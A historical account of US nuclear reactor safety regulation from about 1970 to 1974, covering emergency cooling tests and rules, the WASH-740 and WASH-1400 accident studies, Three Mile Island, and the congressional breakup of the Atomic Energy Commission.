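Shaw gave a growing share of the money to the fast breeder, the type of reactor used in the Fermi plant, which the Commission and the Joint Committee both wanted urgently. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while companies were applying to build dozens of these plants. The regulators had no power to stop the cuts. Peter Morris, who directed reactor licensing, complained that his staff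 could not get the cost and schedule information they needed to set research priorities. Walker is unsure how strongly the regulators objected to the cuts, but thinks protests would have been futile because the Commission supported Shaw.

The Budget Bureau set the total budget, so Shaw was only partly responsible for the shortage. But he decided how to divide the money, and he favoured the reactor he was trying to develop. This affected safety without anyone having to order a regulator to approve an unsafe plant, because the regulatory staff had to judge new reactors without experiments that might have settled their doubts.

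### The cooling tests in Idaho

In November and December 1970, researchers at the Idaho station ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT. They built a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the core, opened a break to let the cooling water escape, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept this water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break. The contractor reported in February 1971 that the tests showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

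The model had only one loop of pipe carrying water to and from the core, while power reactors had two to four, so water that went the wrong way in the model had no second route to the core. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a commercial reactor. But the researchers had not expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods that companies and regulators used to predict how a full-sized system would behave. One scientist who worked on the experiments said he felt fairly sure that the water would reach the core, but could not put a figure on the safety margin.

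Experiments at Oak Ridge raised doubts about the zirconium alloy tubes around the fuel. The alloy becomes brittle as it reacts with hot steam, and if the tubes shattered, the core could collapse into a heap that water could not cool. Manufacturers maintained that the tubes would survive up to 2,700°F, but Oak Ridge found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Its researchers also found that the tubes might swell by more than 100 per cent, compared with a maximum of 60 per cent in industry tests. Swollen tubes could block the flow of water.

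Harold Price appointed a task force under Stephen Hanauer, his technical adviser and a former chairman of the ACRS. Hanauer learned from Shaw's division that eight of the twelve researchers preparing for LOFT in Idaho would soon lose their jobs unless the AEC found more money. The contractor had also dismantled the test model to build a better one, and had no funds to reassemble it.

Price wanted no public discussion until the task force reported, and the AEC did not tell the Joint Committee about the tests, despite its legal duty to keep the committee fully informed. Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and Seaborg then wrote hurriedly to the committee's chairman. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971, about three months after the contractor's report. Keeping the result from the committee is much harder to defend than delaying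 a public announcement, which can be reasonable while a doubtful result is under technical review.

### The interim rules

On 19 June 1971 the AEC announced interim requirements for emergency cooling, effective immediately. A company had to show by calculation that after a loss of cooling water the fuel tubes would get no hotter than 2,300°F, that no more than 1 per cent of the tube metal would react with water or steam, and that the tubes would cool before they became brittle. Because of the Idaho tests, the calculation also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would miss the core. That assumption excluded between a quarter and a third of the emergency water supply.

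Some plants would have to reduce their power to comply, including two reactors in Florida by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent. Shaw, the head of development, complained that the requirements were too conservative, but the Commission issued them anyway.

The Commission rushed the decision. Hanauer's group had not finished its report, and some of the group's members thought the computer programs used to predict cooling were unproven and unreliable. Walker concludes that the AEC published early "primarily for political reasons". It wanted to reassure licensing boards, limit delays to more than fifty pending applications, and have an answer ready for Joint Committee hearings that opened on 22 June. President Richard Nixon had also just endorsed the breeder reactor, and a dispute over reactor safety threatened that programme. The commissioners did have some technical support, because most of Hanauer's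 group thought the work generally confirmed that existing designs were conservative.

William Cottrell, who had criticised the Brookhaven update as too pessimistic, now thought the AEC might be too optimistic. He told the agency that his Oak Ridge colleagues doubted that a 2,300°F limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was opposing a licence for a plant in Massachusetts, called for a halt to new operating licences. In December 1971 the licensing board for the second Indian Point reactor said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant a licence.

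### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

To settle the matter, the AEC held national hearings on the cooling rules from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, with long breaks. The participants mainly debated whether the computer programs could predict the path of the water, and how much heat and oxidation the fuel tubes could withstand before they broke.

The public could not question the AEC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), in person. In a letter titled *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, Siess (1972), the committee's chairman, told the Commission that no ACRS member or employee should take part in the hearing. He wanted the committee to give advice only in written consensus reports. When groups opposing the AEC sought answers from the committee that autumn, it gave them in writing and under oath (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972), which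 kept any disagreement among its members out of cross-examination. Siess's letter came three days after a meeting with the commissioners, but he presented the policy as the committee's own settled view, and nothing in the letter suggests that the commissioners imposed it.

Opponents made a more serious charge, that the AEC had stifled a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Wellock reports this only as an accusation, and adds that the AEC came across as a zealous promoter with little commitment to safety. The charge is plausible given the secrecy of 1971, but it is weaker evidence of pressure than the withheld ACRS letter, for which Walker describes the meeting and the commissioners' reasons.

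While the hearings continued, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and other petitioners asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. The Commission refused. It acknowledged a range of expert opinion but described the critics as "those few who have reservations about some aspect", and said that none of the experts the petitioners relied on supported a shutdown. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The judges asked only whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, and did not decide whether the critics were right about the cooling systems. They noted that the petitioners had not taken part in the hearings on the cooling rules, and that if any critical testimony could force a shutdown, the agency could never consider higher standards without closing existing plants.

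The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff moved towards the critics' position in April 1973. Their *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) proposed lowering the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and adding a numerical limit on oxidation. The Commission adopted both changes in its final rule that December. The interim rule had required only that fuel tubes cool before they became too brittle. Under the final rule, companies had to show that no more than 17 per cent of a tube's thickness would oxidise.

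The new figures came mainly from experiments at Oak Ridge, according to *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001). A researcher named Hobson heated lengths of tube in steam, dropped them into cold water, cut them into rings and squeezed the rings until they broke. Oxygen had turned the outer part of the metal into oxide and made the next layer brittle. From the slow squeezing tests, the staff inferred that a tube at about 275°F lost its ability to bend once those two layers made up 44 per cent of the original wall. They then replaced this measurement with the slightly stricter 17 per cent limit, which they calculated from a standard equation for the reaction between zirconium and steam.

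The commissioners required metal that could still bend, though they could have chosen a looser standard. In other experiments, hot tubes had survived sudden cooling in water with a good margin, but nothing held those tubes in place. In a reactor, the supports and neighbouring rods would pull and push on them. The commissioners called the results reassuring but refused to rely on them, because nobody could calculate all the stresses in a real accident. Hache and Chung think later research justified this caution. In one test, a tube in a bundle of rods broke into pieces with only about 16 per cent oxidation, although it had reached a temperature well above the American limit.

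The final rule is therefore evidence that laboratory experts could change AEC policy, even after officials had tried to keep their findings quiet. The rule did not replace the missing large-scale tests. Walker thinks the cooling problems proved solvable with time, money and effort, and he blames the AEC for turning a technical question into "a public relations disaster".

### Hanauer's memo on containments

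On 20 September 1972, during the hearings, Hanauer wrote an internal memo about a different safeguard, the pressure-suppression containments used at many reactors. In these, steam from a broken pipe passes through a pool of water or a bed of ice and condenses. This lowers the pressure, so the containment can be smaller or weaker. But if the steam bypasses the water or ice, the pressure may rise beyond what the building can withstand. Hanauer thought the disadvantages outweighed the advantages and recommended that the AEC discourage the design and eventually stop accepting it in new applications.

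Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, replied five days later. He called the idea attractive in some ways and conceded that ordinary containments were simpler. But the regulatory staff, the ACRS and the industry had all accepted pressure suppression, and Hendrie warned that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". A ban would also raise doubts about plants already running and block others under review.

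Hendrie's main argument against a ban was the effect it would have on the industry, and there is no record that Shaw's division pressured him to make it. By 1972 a senior member of the regulatory staff was himself considering the future of nuclear power in a safety decision. A regulator could reasonably decline to ban an established design on one expert's advice, and Hanauer had not shown that these containments would fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists later obtained the memos through a freedom-of-information request. The memos drew attention again in 2011 after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, when 44 operating American reactors had pressure-suppression containments.

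## The study's release and the attempt to replace it, 1971 to 1979

In 1965 the AEC told David Pesonen that no new accident study existed. When other opponents of nuclear power asked for the Brookhaven update, the agency refused to release it. According to Wellock, the AEC also turned down Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, but promised "an entirely new revision" of WASH-740.

In early 1971 the AEC split the promised work in two. Milton Shaw's development division would explain the agency's approach to safety, and the regulatory staff would write a new WASH-740 that included probabilities. The agency gave the accident study a few people and about $200,000. The regulatory staff had dozens of licence applications to review and made no progress on the study.

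### How the update came out

The law had changed since Pesonen's request. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone could ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason, and could sue if the agency refused. The agency then had to show the court that one of the law's exemptions applied. Classified papers were exempt, but nobody had classified the update. The papers were drafts and letters, however, so the AEC might have relied on a separate exemption for internal memoranda, and a court would not necessarily have ordered their release.

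In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the update. The AEC's leaders concluded that they had to release it, and they did so without a court ruling. Wellock gives no exact date for the release, but he places the threat before a Commission meeting at the end of May. By September the AEC was answering the resulting publicity, so the release probably came in the late spring or summer.

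The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* instead says that the AEC released an accident report only after someone leaked it to the group in 1973. If that report was the update, the leak and Cherry's threat could both have contributed to its release. But Wellock's version is more reliable, because it draws on AEC records and *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* dates WASH-1400 to January 1975, nine months too early.

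The AEC had no finished report to release, only the project's papers, so readers could see the officials' correspondence as well as Brookhaven's estimates of 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The papers had document numbers by June 1980, when Grossman (1980) made a freedom-of-information request for "Document 136", an April 1965 letter from the Battelle Memorial Institute to Stanley Szawlewicz of the development division.

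On 10 November 1974 *The New York Times* used correspondence from AEC files to report that the agency had suppressed the study. Caplan (1974), the president of an environmental group in Oswego, New York, summarised the story the next day in a letter to L. Manning Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation. As Caplan understood it, the AEC had feared that publication would harm plans for reactors at Oyster Creek and at Nine Mile Point, eight miles from Oswego. Caplan asked the AEC to hold public hearings on the update before licensing any more reactors at Nine Mile Point, and to rescind the licence of one it had already approved.

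In 1965, the AEC had worried about more than opponents of particular sites. The damage estimates had been public for more than a year when the story appeared, so the new information was why the AEC had withheld them. Congress had approved the break-up of the AEC the month before, so the story could not have caused it.

Outsiders also used the courts and the Freedom of Information Act to get papers from the ACRS. The committee later opened its minutes and its consultants' reports to the public. Until then, according to a notice on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission website, the public had seen only a limited selection.

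### Why the AEC wanted a new study

Gravel's request was one of several reasons for the new study. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, the AEC had to describe the environmental effects of each plant it licensed. It left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of these descriptions because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for that figure. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court also ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards. Nixon then appointed commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment, including a new chairman, the economist James Schlesinger.

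The Joint Committee wanted the study too. Other congressional committees had begun to challenge its control of nuclear energy, and Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the Joint Committee's staff, suggested that a report on accident risks would help the committee regain the initiative.

In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, the regulatory staff's technical adviser, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the AEC wanted to lead the work. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. Hanauer also had doubts and wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" But he thought that estimating consequences without probabilities would produce "another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified".

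In August the AEC's chairman told the Joint Committee that the study would support recommendations on extending the Price-Anderson Act. Hendrie (1979) reported this in a policy statement he sent to Congress as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in January 1975. This was the third time the AEC had studied reactor accidents because Congress had to decide about insurance.

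The AEC's leaders also hoped for a particular result. R. E. Hollingsworth, the general manager, thought the new report would "bury WASH-740", in the words of Tom Murley, an AEC employee who kept notes on the discussions. Schlesinger expected it to show that reactor designs were far more cautious than necessary.

James Ramey, the commissioner who had promised Congress the 1964 update, was less hopeful. He did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents until the probabilities were convincing. The nuclear industry agreed, asking why anyone should study the consequences if accidents proved very unlikely. At first the Commission went along with Ramey and described the project as a study of probabilities with an "exploration of implications". The public would have learned as little about the overall risk from such a study as it had from Brookhaven's.

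Ramey also saw that the study could help public relations. He added a section, later the executive summary, that compared reactors with familiar dangers such as cars and aeroplanes. But in January 1973 he was still resisting work on the consequences of accidents, and joked, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Dixy Lee Ray, a biologist on the Commission, pointed out that anyone could combine Rasmussen's probabilities with the damage figures in WASH-740.

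Once the AEC had decided to release the update, Ramey's position made little sense, because the public was about to see much worse consequences with no reliable probabilities. At the end of May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million per reactor-year for the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences, and one in 10 billion for the chance of his worst case, 1,400 early deaths. Ramey agreed to let the full study go ahead and left the Commission a month later.

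Rasmussen had based the estimate on the chance that a reactor vessel would burst, and had done little of the detailed analysis. But in September he told the Joint Committee that the upper-limit calculations in WASH-740 were "far from reality" and that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. By predicting his findings eleven months before the draft appeared, he made it easier for critics to doubt his independence.

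### How the method worked

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme.

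The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the final version of WASH-1400, explains the method with a large pipe break. Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Suppose also that three safeguards each fail once in 100 times: the emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactive material from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. If the failures are independent, the chance that the pipe breaks and all three fail is

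1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per reactor-year.

But in the study's example all three safeguards need electricity. They need alternating current to supply the energy and direct current to run the controls, and losing either one disables them. If each supply fails once in 1,000 times, the fault tree adds the two chances and gives about one in 500 for a loss of power. The pipe break and the loss of power then occur together with a probability of

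1/1,000 × 1/500 = 1/500,000 per reactor-year.

This is 2,000 times the first answer, and adding a fourth safeguard that ran on the same electricity would hardly reduce it. The dependence on electricity also simplifies the event tree. Electric power and the three safeguards can each work or fail, which gives sixteen possible sequences after the pipe breaks, but about half of them can be removed because none of the safeguards can work without power.

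A dispute that began in 1969 had shown how much shared causes of failure mattered. An AEC consultant had warned that a reactor might fail to shut down when it needed to. General Electric put the odds of this at less than one in 400 trillion, which Hanauer called "nonsense". Other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

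Rasmussen's team needed failure rates for thousands of parts. Reactors had operated for only a few hundred reactor-years, too little to establish most of these rates, so the team borrowed data from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants. For most parts, the highest plausible failure rate was 10 or 100 times the lowest, and for a few it was 1,000 times. A computer drew values at random from these ranges to find how uncertain the combined result was. The team then estimated the harm for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and nearby population.

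The study took three years, sixty people and about $4 million. Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, and neither the regulatory nor the development division directed the work. But the AEC paid for it and housed most of it at headquarters, and Levine, who ran it day to day, was an AEC employee. The study was more independent of the AEC's divisions than of the commissioners, who had debated what it should cover.

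### One in a million and one in 17,000

The AEC published a draft in August 1974, and the NRC published the final report in October 1975. The table gives the main estimates for one reactor. Early deaths are those from radiation sickness within about a year and exclude later cancer deaths.

| Estimate | What it measures | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen, May 1973 | A core melt with serious health consequences | 1 in 1 million |
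| Rasmussen, May 1973 | The worst case, with 1,400 early deaths | 1 in 10 billion |
| Draft, August 1974 | Any core melt | 1 in 17,000 |
| Final report, October 1975 | Any core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Final report, October 1975 | 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| Final report, October 1975 | 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| Final report, October 1975 | The worst case, with 3,300 early deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

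Wellock calls the estimate of May 1973 "wide of the mark" because AEC officials had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and the draft made it almost sixty times as likely, at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect a core melt about every seventeen years. However, Rasmussen's first figure covered only melts that seriously harmed people. The closest figure in the final report, for accidents with ten or more early deaths, is lower than his guess. He was further off on the worst accidents, since the final report made an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths 100 times as likely as he had made one with 1,400 deaths.

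The two kinds of estimate differ so much because Rasmussen's team expected most melted cores to burn through the concrete floor into the ground, which would trap most of the radioactive material. The most likely core melt would cause less than one death and less than $1 million in damage outside the plant. The team also found that core melts would result mainly from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause. A burst reactor vessel, on which Rasmussen had based his first estimate, would contribute little.

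WASH-1400's worst case was not much milder than those in the older studies. Its estimate of 3,300 early deaths, though for a much larger reactor, nearly matches the 3,400 deaths in WASH-740, and its maximum of $14 billion in damage is not far below Brookhaven's $17 billion. The new element was its estimate that the probability of such losses was about one in a billion.

The executive summary stated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to cause large numbers of deaths than 100 nuclear plants were. This comparison counted only early deaths. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance, the same summary estimated 170 cancers a year, which would total about 5,000 if that rate continued for thirty years.

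### The first critics

The AEC's regulatory staff were among the first to review the draft. In their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974), they called it a "significant breakthrough" and agreed that the overall risk was very low. They thought its estimate for core melts was too high and some of its estimates of harm were too low, and they wanted better treatment of design and manufacturing errors. They questioned whether the two plants that Rasmussen's team had analysed, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, could represent a hundred others.

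They considered the treatment of earthquakes "too shallow". The team had estimated that the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant was designed to withstand was between one in 10,000 and one in a million per year. It had put the chance that safety systems would then fail badly enough to melt the core at between one in ten and one in 100, and treated the combined risk as insignificant. But multiplying the higher figure from each range gives a yearly chance of one in 100,000, about a sixth of the draft's total for all core melts.

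The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s was over 400 times what the draft predicted. Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* reports that the group's chairman blamed methods that had already failed to predict accidents in the aerospace industry. The factor of 400 is hard to believe if it refers only to how often cores would melt. It would mean one melt in about 42 reactor-years, and American commercial plants of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without any. The figure makes more sense if the critics were also counting greater harm from each accident. They had a stronger complaint about publicity, saying that in the AEC's public summaries the study's "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished".

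In April 1975, a committee of the American Physical Society, the professional body of physicists, reported that it saw no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents but had no confidence in the draft's absolute probabilities. *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), an article in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, the FAS Public Interest Report, describes how the committee recalculated the harm from a severe accident. The committee estimated 3,000 to 20,000 genetic defects, compared with 310 in the draft. Each exposed person's risk of dying of cancer would also rise by about one in a thousand. Among 10 million people, that comes to some 10,000 deaths, although doctors might never detect them among the two million cancer deaths expected anyway.

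### The NRC withdraws its support

When the NRC released the final report in October 1975, its chairman called it a "soundly based and impressive work". Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group that included both critics and defenders of the study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara, chaired the group.

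Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called WASH-1400 a "conscientious and honest effort" and considered its combination of event trees and fault trees sound. They could not tell whether its estimate for core melts was too high or too low, but were certain that it understated the uncertainty. They found that it had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and did not adequately treat failures with a shared cause. They found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly, and thought the study team had evaded some valid criticisms.

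A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed why the study might have put the risk too high or too low. The fire burned through cables that served many safety systems at once, the kind of shared cause of failure that the reviewers thought the study had underestimated. But the operators improvised another way to cool the core, and the study did not account for such improvisation.

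One reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. The largest commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. By the statistical rule of three, that record shows only that the chance of a melt is probably below one in 100 per reactor-year. WASH-1400 put the chance 200 times lower than that, an estimate readers could accept only by trusting its models.

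Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examined the group's findings alongside earlier reviews for the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average estimate was probably twelve times too high. But it also found the stated range of uncertainty thirteen times too narrow, so industry analysts and the Lewis group agreed on the study's most serious numerical fault.

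In its statement of 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, and to send out copies only with the Lewis report attached. Hendrie told Congress that the NRC still supported wider use of the study's method, risk assessment, where the data were good enough. The staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, since an error that affected every estimate equally would not change the order.

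The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television episode *Nuclear Reactors* presented the decision as a government admission that some of its reassurances about nuclear safety were unfounded. Ramey had added a comparison with everyday risks for public relations, and the part of WASH-1400 that the NRC disowned most completely grew out of that comparison.

### What Three Mile Island vindicated

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Water escaped as it would through a small break in a pipe. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactive material escaped.

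Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, while the AEC's long hearings on emergency cooling had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC still gave small leaks and operator errors too little attention in its research and regulation. The accident supported the team's ranking of risks and Lewis's warning that the NRC had not acted on it.

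The accident did not confirm the study's probabilities. If a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in the first 300 or so is about 1.5 per cent. If accidents are five times as likely, the upper limit of the study's stated uncertainty, the chance is about 7 per cent. One accident cannot establish the true frequency, but this one fits more easily with the wider uncertainty that Lewis and his colleagues had described.

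After the accident, the NRC also revised the policy on Class 9 accidents that the AEC had defended in the early 1970s. Its interim policy statement, *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, changed how environmental reviews would consider severe accidents of very low probability. The NRC says that Rasmussen's approach, which engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment, has since come to play a major role in its regulation.

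## How Congress split the Commission, 1970 to 1977

In 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson threatened to split the AEC, and in 1961 two former agency lawyers recommended doing so. Congress split it in 1974. By then the AEC had lost much of the public's trust through disputes over radiation, the environment and emergency cooling, but the bill that abolished it grew out of President Nixon's plans for energy research.

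Walker begins his history with two books that show how far opinion had divided. In 1971 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, and William Corliss, a technical writer, predicted nuclear power "so cheap and so abundant" that it would speed the development of poor countries. In 1969 Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan had warned that a single accident might kill tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of Americans. The AEC had withheld Brookhaven's estimate of 45,000 deaths, but numbers that alarming had entered the debate anyway.

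### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limits

In 1969 two scientists funded by the AEC attacked its radiation limits. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, had set up a biomedical division at the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California to study how radiation affected people. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, worked with him.

Tamplin's quarrel with the AEC began over the physicist Ernest Sternglass's claim that fallout from weapons tests had caused about 400,000 infant deaths in the United States. Tamplin reviewed the evidence and concluded that the number was at most about 4,000. AEC officials wanted him to publish his criticism of Sternglass for general readers and put his own estimate in a technical journal, much as Clifford Beck had planned to divide the Brookhaven update. Tamplin refused.

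Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the public an average radiation dose of 170 millirem a year, not counting natural and medical sources. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that harm was proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. They calculated that if all 200 million Americans received 170 millirem every year, about 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They called for cutting the limit to a tenth or less.

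AEC officials replied that nuclear plants released so little radiation that the public would never receive such a dose. This was a good answer, because even on Gofman and Tamplin's own assumption, an average dose of 1 millirem would cause about 100 cases a year, and nuclear plants exposed the public to far less than 1 millirem on average. But if plants could operate so far below the limit, the AEC had little reason to keep it so high. In June 1971 the agency proposed design guidelines that would hold exposure near a plant to about a hundredth of what its rules had allowed. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1972 that the 170-millirem limit was unnecessarily high. It estimated that if everyone received that dose, it would most likely cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year.

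The dispute damaged the AEC's reputation even though the agency had moved a long way towards its critics on the limits. Livermore cut Tamplin's research staff in 1970. He and Gofman called this a reprisal, which the laboratory and the AEC denied. Even people who could not judge the cancer estimates could see that the agency responsible for radiation safety also controlled the budgets of scientists who questioned it.

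### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The AEC had weaker grounds for resisting the National Environmental Policy Act. From January 1970 the act required it to consider environmental effects such as the heated water that plants discharged into rivers and bays, which the AEC had said it lacked authority to regulate. Its commissioners and staff feared that a broad reading of the law would delay plants when the country needed electricity.

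The agency therefore wrote narrow rules. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental effects other than radiation unless someone raised them. Nobody could raise them in hearings that the AEC had announced before 4 March 1971, more than a year after the law took effect. If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for water quality for example, the AEC would not do its own assessment of the damage. It would not consider changes to plants that already had construction permits until their owners applied for operating licenses.

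A citizens' group challenged these rules in a case about a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC on all four points. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's interpretation made a mockery of the law. The AEC had to weigh each plant's environmental harm against its benefits, even if no one objected, and redo its reviews for dozens of plants.

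The court changed what the AEC had to consider but left the same five commissioners in charge of promotion and licensing. Supporters of the combined AEC had argued that a single agency could best balance safety against the benefits of nuclear power. The ruling weakened that practical argument, because the AEC had tried to avoid doing the balancing in this case.

### Schlesinger and Ray change the agency

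James Schlesinger, who came from the White House budget office, replaced Seaborg as chairman in August 1971, a few weeks after the ruling, and decided not to appeal it. That October he told a meeting of nuclear executives that the AEC should act as a referee serving the public interest, and that the industry would have to fight its own political and commercial battles. L. Manning Muntzing replaced Harold Price as director of regulation that autumn.

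Schlesinger left early in 1973, and Dixy Lee Ray succeeded him. In May she moved safety research from Milton Shaw's development division to a separate division, and Shaw resigned soon afterwards. The researchers still worked under the general manager, however, rather than the regulatory staff.

Schlesinger and Ray made these changes without a new law, so the AEC's structure had not made reform impossible. But a later chairman could have reversed the changes just as easily. Schlesinger and Ray had also inherited the hearings on emergency cooling, which ran until July 1973 and kept the old complaints in the news.

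### The White House plans

President Nixon did not at first propose to separate promotion from safety. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a report by the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), traces the idea through three White House plans. In 1971 Nixon asked Congress to combine seven departments into four, one of them a Department of Natural Resources. That department would have set the policy and budget for the AEC's research, but the AEC would have kept its operating functions and its separate identity. Congress did not pass the plan.

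On 29 June 1973 Nixon tried again, with a $10 billion, five-year programme of energy research. He wanted an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) to take over the AEC's laboratories, weapons work and reactor development, along with research on coal and other fuels from elsewhere in the government. A five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would handle licensing. He also revived his proposal for a natural resources department, which was controversial and delayed the rest of the plan.

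Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on the United States in October 1973. In a televised address on 7 November about making the country self-sufficient in energy, Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency separately to speed its approval. Members of both houses introduced new bills within weeks.

The Senate committee attributed the change between 1971 and 1973 to the growing importance of energy research and a wish to make the best use of the AEC's staff and facilities. The AEC had by far the largest energy laboratories in the government, so the planners built the new agency around them. Its single administrator was supposed to develop every source of energy, and licensing private reactors did not fit that job. The White House therefore needed a separate agency for the licensing staff, even if it cared little about conflicts of interest.

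### Holifield's bill

Chet Holifield sponsored the House bill, H.R. 11510, and chaired the committee that reported it. He also belonged to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which listed him in the same Congress as chairman of its subcommittee on licensing.

In its report of 7 December 1973, the House Committee on Government Operations justified the bill almost entirely by the energy shortage. It wanted a "centrally-directed attack on energy problems" and an end to scattered research. The AEC would remain as the regulator, renamed the Nuclear Energy Commission, with the same commissioners and a much smaller organisation. It would protect the public and the environment from nuclear hazards and prevent the theft of nuclear material.

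Even this version would have given the commissioners no reactor programme to promote. But it would have kept the same people in charge and the culture they had helped to create. The House passed the bill on 19 December by 355 votes to 25, according to *93rd Congress > House > Vote 525* in Voteview's database of congressional votes.

### Ribicoff's changes

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut chaired the subcommittee that handled the bill in the Senate. The subcommittee's witnesses included Norman Rasmussen, and Ray and other AEC officials, who supported the reorganisation. On 10 December 1973 it heard from the former commissioner James Ramey and from Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

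Environmental groups told the senators that ERDA might favour nuclear power over other sources, and that the new regulator needed enough authority to do its job. The subcommittee called Ray back in March 1974 to answer these concerns. It then rewrote much of the bill and approved it 5 to 0 in April, and the full committee approved it 10 to 0 in May.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations described the AEC's regulatory side, which had one laboratory and about 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees, as "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the AEC spent $9 million on regulation, 3.8 per cent of its combined budget for regulation and civilian reactor development. The proposed regulatory budget for 1975 was $68 million, or 13.4 per cent. Over the same period, the number of nuclear plants running, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 297. The regulatory budget had therefore grown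 much faster than the industry, but it was still small beside the development budget. The AEC projected 1,000 reactors by 2000, compared with 43 in 1974.

The committee worried about theft as well as accidents. The AEC expected companies to start using large amounts of plutonium in reactor fuel, and it conceded that skilled terrorists could make a credible bomb with 44 pounds of it. An internal AEC study had found the existing protection of such material "entirely inadequate", partly because it got less attention than reactor safety. The senators therefore gave the protection of nuclear material its own office, equal in rank to the office for reactors.

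The Senate passed its version on 15 August 1974, six days after Gerald Ford succeeded Nixon. By then the bill dealt with energy in general and included a section amending the law on daylight saving time. Holifield, Ribicoff and their colleagues settled the differences in a conference committee that reported on 8 October.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the regulator | Nuclear Energy Commission | Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
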